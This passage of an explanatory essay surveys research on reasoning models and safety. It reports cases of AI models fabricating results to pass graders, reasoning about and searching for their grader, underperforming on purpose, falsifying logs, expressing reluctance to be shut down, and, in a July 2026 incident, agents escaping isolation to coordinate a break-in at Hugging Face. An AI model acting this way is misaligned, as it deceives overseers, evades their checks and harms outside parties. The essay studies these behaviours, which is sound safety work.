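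An objective is harder to find. In training, a rule scores every result, but the finished model cannot consult that rule and has to judge from what it has learned whether an answer looks right. Chains often state a goal in a sentence such as "I need to find...", but a stated goal doesn't supply a score. When the model had three different answers to the seating problem, it had no number to rank them by.

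The chain also doesn't try many options. The planners in the Wall tests scored 9,000 action sequences for a single plan. The longest answer DeepSeek allowed in training was 65,536 tokens, which is enough for about 200 attempts of 300 tokens each, and many of R1's attempts repeat earlier ones. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a task about discovering which elements combine. R1 came close to human performance, but it used a larger share of its attempts on new combinations that failed than people or o1 did.

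The wide comparison of chains of reasoning happens in training, where R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million chains over 10,400 steps. Training therefore amortizes a search over ways of reasoning, and the finished model uses what it learned to do a small amount of direct optimization on each new problem. This makes a reasoning model a hybrid of the kind Millidge thought most likely.

Long reasoning also resembles Wentworth's general-purpose search, since both accept a wide range of goals. Part of the search takes place in the text, and a user can redirect it by changing the prompt. The model might still pursue aims that its prompt doesn't mention.

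Tools can give a model an exact score, which a single chain of reasoning lacks, and extra samples can give it more candidates to choose from. A model that can run a program's tests, for example, can keep revising until they pass. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI had a version of o1 write many programs for each problem and used test cases and a learned scoring function to choose 50 to submit. The system earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for programs submitted at random.

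Developers could spend much more on some problems. The technical primer on o1 repeats an estimate that a typical query costs about a cent, while solving some problems would be worth millions of dollars. If developers spent that money on generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, they would be running a wide search, with the usual risk of choosing a bad answer that the scorer rates highly.

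### Why rewarding results may be dangerous

Abram Demski, who had earlier distinguished selection from control, argued in *o1 is a bad idea* that this way of training makes language models less safe. Demski argues that earlier models absorbed human concepts from text, so GPT-4, when asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, does not suggest killing everything that could get cancer. But these concepts are rough copies, and Demski doubts that they would survive strong optimization. More reinforcement learning therefore brings developers closer to having to specify what they want exactly right.

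Demski also objects that training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers. That includes better reasoning, but also subtle ways for the model to prompt itself, using words that help it without meaning what they appear to mean. In principle, a model could develop a private language.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* adds that a model trained only to imitate text is under little pressure to exceed human ability, and has no reason to lie strategically because nobody trained it to plan ahead. Training on results rewards planning directly. The paper accepts programs that combine many calls to an imitative model, including chains of thought, but objects to reinforcement learning that makes the model itself more capable.

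These arguments apply to training, whether or not the finished model searches, and their strength depends on the reward. A rule that checks a numerical answer against the correct one is hard to exploit. DeepSeek used such rules for reasoning tasks because it had seen learned reward models exploited during large-scale reinforcement learning. For general requests, which had no such rules, it used learned rewards based on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

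DeepSeek's training also did little to keep the model close to its starting point. It included a small penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, but every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting how far the model could eventually go.

### Narrow search in readable text

A reasoning model considers few options compared with a planner that scores thousands, and most of them come from what it learned by predicting human text. A commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that o1 relies heavily on this learning to decide what to try next when it backtracks, so training cannot easily remove its understanding of ordinary language. This reliance should also make bizarre plans rare among the options it considers. But reinforcement learning can weaken this protection by changing which options the model proposes.

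The other advantage is that people can read the chain. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity because overseers can look for an intention to misbehave in the model's own words. They add that some misbehavior will still go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI's announcement of o1 says monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered. The company therefore decided not to train o1's chains to comply with its policies, and to show users a summary instead of the chain.

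In another comment on Demski's essay, the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo ranked four designs from safest to least safe:

1. Models with little reinforcement learning, which people combine into larger systems with ordinary programs.
2. Models trained to write long chains, with measures to keep the chains faithful to the real reasoning.
3. The same models without those measures, so that the chains turn into a specialized jargon.
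4. Models that reason in internal activations and not in text.

Kokotajlo expected companies to move down the list because each design would be more capable than the one before it. He also stressed that readable reasoning lets people notice when their methods for instilling good values have failed, so they can try again, but doesn't itself give a system good values.

DeepSeek encountered a mild form of the pressure that Kokotajlo described. R1-Zero was trained with no reward for readability, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made R1's reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance.

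Models' written reasoning is becoming harder to read. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI researchers conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that written reasoning will become less reliable for monitoring models as they grow more intelligent.

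## What experiments show about longer reasoning and misbehavior

In the classical picture of a dangerous planner, a system with the wrong goal finds better ways to pursue it the longer it searches, so more deliberation should make its misbehavior more systematic and more useful to that goal. Researchers can test this with reasoning models by varying how long a model thinks. The results are easy to misread, because models think longer about harder problems, and the models that reason most have also had the most reinforcement learning and are often the most capable. A change that seems to come from longer reasoning may instead come from what the training reward taught or from greater capability.

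### Whether longer reasoning makes errors more consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently producing the same wrong result or by being "a hot mess" whose errors serve no goal. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

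Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

where $q_i$ is the $i$-th question. Suppose a coding agent's program has to pass four tests. One agent fails the same test every time. Its error is 0.25, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another agent also fails one test each time, but a random one. Its error is again 0.25, but its average score on each test is 0.75, which makes the squared bias 0.0625 and the variance 0.1875. Its error-incoherence is 75 percent.

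Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed reported bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about attitudes relevant to safety. The researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions.

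This trend might only reflect difficulty, since models reason longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. On GPQA, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer group were substantially more incoherent. Splitting the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

The opposite happened when Hägele and colleagues changed the length themselves by raising the reasoning budget, a setting for how much the model should think. This improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to backtrack and correct itself. Averaging several answers also lowered error-incoherence, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If variance makes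 up three quarters of the error, averaging three answers reduces its share to half. An agent that acts in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

The budget experiment is better evidence of what length itself does. When a model happens to reason longer than usual about a question, it may have gotten lost, which would produce both the long reasoning and the inconsistent answers. Any model may also be able to make a plausible case for more of the possible answers in a long chain of reasoning than in a short one. The evidence therefore links long reasoning to inconsistent errors but doesn't show that more thinking causes them.

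### What the incoherence measure leaves out

The essay *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that "incoherence" ordinarily means an inability to pursue a goal, but the paper's measure is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it rarely makes mistakes. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

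The essay also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which they interpret as the models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. But the small models were too weak to follow the procedure, so their bias doesn't show that they had a different aim.

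Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state evolves step by step, and only a vanishing fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. The critic replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet language models do it. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so counting possible systems is the same mistake that Turner found in arguments that count possible goals.

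A member of the research team accepted some of the criticism and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The team had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. That last kind of coherence matters most to the classical argument, and an agent would have it if it steadily pursued a bad goal during one long task.

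The tasks also had clear right answers, so they gave the models little opportunity to pursue a badly chosen reward. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to come to dominate as models become more capable if the reward itself is wrong. In a summary on Anthropic's website, they suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, such as an AI that gets distracted by French poetry while running a nuclear power plant. They add that models could still coherently pursue bad goals that people trained into them.

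### Longer reasoning on questions about safety

Longer reasoning could also change what a model decides, whether or not it makes errors more consistent. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason more. They tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, in two setups. In one, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

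One task mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with long reasoning. When R1 chose how long to think about questions with five irrelevant statements, its accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest. In another task, Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, it relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. These errors are systematic, but they come from misplaced attention rather than a wrong goal. Longer reasoning did not hurt performance on standard arithmetic tests.

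Gema and colleagues then ran 15 sets of safety questions. In one set, for example, they asked the model how it felt about being unplugged because its developers had built a better assistant. The table gives the share of answers in which the model accepted being turned off.

| Model | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71–72% | 71–72% |

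Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people, while questioning whether the feeling was real. This fits the classical prediction, but only for one model. Trends on the other safety questions were mostly flat or noisy.

The fall in shutdown acceptance from 60 to 47 percent is also a weak sign of a goal, since the model was choosing an answer and not acting to avoid shutdown. On questions with two options, a model that answers at random accepts shutdown half the time, so the fall could mean that longer reasoning left the model less settled on an answer. In an example from the *Hot Mess* experiments that supports this explanation, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt to a question about being disconnected.

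Experiments on honesty found the opposite of what the classical view predicts. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which telling the truth means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth means losing a raise of between \$1,000 and \$100,000. The models included three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two of Qwen3 and the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Each model chose either immediately or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Without reasoning, the models favored honesty about 80 percent of the time. Reasoning made them significantly more likely to favor it, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

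The content of the reasoning doesn't fully explain this. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from a set of reasoning chains and asked another model to predict it. The predictions were about 97 percent accurate for chains that ended in honesty but only 53 percent, close to chance, for those that ended in deception. Many chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons. Rewording the question, sampling again or adding noise to the model's activations turned many deceptive choices into honest ones, but honest choices mostly stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning moves a model among its possible answers until it settles into its most stable one, which in these models is usually honesty. If so, longer reasoning would help much less in a model whose most stable answer was a bad one.

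*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested how GPT-5.4 mini responded to reports of bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5 percent of the time at the lowest of four levels of reasoning effort and 65.8 percent at the highest. This difference is within the margin of error, and changing the prompt had a larger effect.

### What the training taught

If longer reasoning mostly strengthens whatever tendency a model already has, its effect should depend on training. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested this in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. They trained versions of each on data ranging from all ordinary instructions to all examples of reward hacking, in which an answer earns a high score by exploiting the way it is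 graded. As each model generated text, they used a classifier on its activations to estimate how likely the model was to be reward hacking.

Prompting models to reason before answering raised this estimate in Llama and Falcon versions whose training data contained 5 or 10 percent hacking examples. The effect was weak or reversed in Qwen. In versions trained with 50 or 90 percent, the estimate was already high and changed little, and in versions trained with none, it stayed low however long they reasoned. Reasoning therefore amplified an existing fault but did not create one. However, the models had learned by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning on a faulty reward. The longest reasoning was 512 tokens, and the estimate measured internal activity, which can rise while the model's behavior stays the same.

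Reinforcement learning itself seems to matter a lot. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic jobs with tools, such as analyzing logs or speeding up a program, which they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one job, R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It found that the checker only looked for plausible numbers, so it made them up. The table gives results for six of the models, including how often they took shortcuts on harder versions of the jobs.

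| Model | Jobs completed correctly | Runs with a shortcut, standard jobs | Runs with a shortcut, harder jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero make the cleanest comparison because both started from the same pretrained model. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning on checkable results. R1-Zero was only slightly better at the tasks but took shortcuts more than 20 times as often. Thaman points out that all of the two models' later training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning, because R1-Zero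 learned to write long chains of thought during training.

Results from the other models suggest that neither reinforcement learning nor reasoning inevitably leads to shortcuts. Opus 4.5 completed the most jobs and took no shortcuts on the standard versions. Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of its training, alongside work on safety and helpfulness. Yet all 13 models took shortcuts at least as often on the harder versions, where doing the work honestly required about twice as many steps, as on the standard ones. When several jobs formed a chain, the shortcut rate rose sharply at the fifth job, the first whose result the agent could not check itself.

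Stricter checks and less access to the grader's files cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with no significant loss of correct work. In 72 percent of cases with visible reasoning, the reasoning included an explicit justification for the shortcut, usually that it was a sensible way to save effort. A monitor reading the reasoning would find no such justification in the other 28 percent.

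*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that reward hacking increased during training in a smaller testbed. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4 percent to 41 percent after fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3 percent after fine-tuning and 17 percent after reinforcement learning. Reward hacking also carried over to a separate set of programming problems, where between 5 and 40 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits.

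### Reasoning about the grader

Training on results can also change what a model thinks about. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 wrote more and more about how its work might be graded or monitored during a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. OpenAI calls this metagaming. In tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the share of attempts in which it mentioned being tested this way rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training had included no such tests.

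In a test that puts the model under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning was not the cause. In another test, a high score on a set of questions would stop the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its reasoning about being evaluated grew during training in that test, but not when a low score would stop deployment instead.

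Metagaming occurred alongside both good and bad behavior. In many of these tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high. In one, which checks whether the model gives a safety board a false copy of its earlier answers, the rate fluctuated during training with no significant net change. OpenAI is concerned that a model that behaves well because it expects to be checked may behave differently when it thinks nobody will check. During the later stages of training, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of attempts, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. In the test that rewards doing badly on purpose, metagaming rose over the same stages from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

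This evidence counts somewhat against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce agents that seek reward. The model wrote explicitly about maximizing its reward and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader. Turner noted that a model may use words like "reward" loosely. Loose wording is a weaker explanation for the search, though the model could still have been looking for the grader as a means of passing the test.

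### Instrumental goals during training

The studies of reward hacking concern shortcuts on particular tasks, but the classical worry also includes instrumental aims such as self-preservation. Researchers introduced the InstrumentalEval benchmark in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to express such aims. Its 76 tasks cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another language model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning.

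Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the benchmark on 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that can be verified, for example by checking a numerical answer.) The rate was 25 percent (19 of 76 tasks) after the model had learned from example answers and 38 percent (29 tasks) after direct preference optimization. It peaked at 46 percent (35 tasks) early in reinforcement learning and ended at 12 percent (9 tasks). A version with 32 billion parameters also ended lower, starting at 36 percent and finishing at 22 percent.

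This is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more instrumental reasoning. Much of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. A developer who tested the model only at the start and end would have missed the rise.

But the measurements are rough. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of answers on average, and on 55 percent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. If the later versions wrote longer chains, the limit could have cut some off before they reached a plan, which would lower the final rate. Like the shutdown questions, the benchmark records what a model writes, not what it would do with real tools.

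### What capability adds

A model has to be able to find a flaw in its evaluation before it can exploit it. In one of the environments in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ended training with a reward-hacking rate of only 8 percent and little ability to predict what the evaluator would accept or work out how to exploit it. Noticeable hacking appeared only in larger models that had developed this ability. Among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, versions trained to follow instructions scored higher on this ability than the original versions, although their safety training partly kept them from using it.

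Thaman's results show that capability is not enough to produce misbehavior. Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of jobs, but o3 took shortcuts on 11.8 percent of runs and Opus 4.5 took none. A model's capability seems to determine which exploits it can find, and its training largely determines whether it uses them.

It is unclear whether greater capability makes the remaining errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors also became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. According to the critical essay on the paper, the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU or GPQA became more consistent with size in four of five groups of questions and slightly less consistent only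 in the hardest group.

### Sustained misbehavior by many agents

The incident that most resembles the classical worry took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evidence about how they behaved comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

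OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Around 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many recognized that the attack was outside the work they had been given.

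The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could pass, rather than to steal the answers. Many of those that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. This resembles Thaman's finding that models take more shortcuts when honest work gets harder. Breaking into another company's systems was a means to a passing mark, the kind of intermediate aim that instrumental convergence predicts.

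At first sight, days of organized effort contradict the finding that long reasoning makes failures incoherent. But the *Hot Mess* measure would probably have called this behavior incoherent too. Score each agent 1 if it takes part and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the intended result, and let $p$ be the share that takes part. The average error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

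$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1 - p$$

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 that joined in would be 6 percent of them, and the error-incoherence would be 94 percent. Misbehavior that is rare across attempts can still be purposeful when it occurs, and a large enough group of agents will include many that misbehave. The agents could also correct one another's mistakes, and Hägele and colleagues expect such correction to make errors more consistent.

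The agents worked for a long time, they were highly capable, and at least one of the models involved was an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. It is unclear how much each of these factors contributed, because nobody ran the same test with agents that reasoned less or had a different training history. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing from its data. Still, the motive METR found fits the experiments on reward hacking better than those on self-preservation, since the agents broke rules to pass a test.
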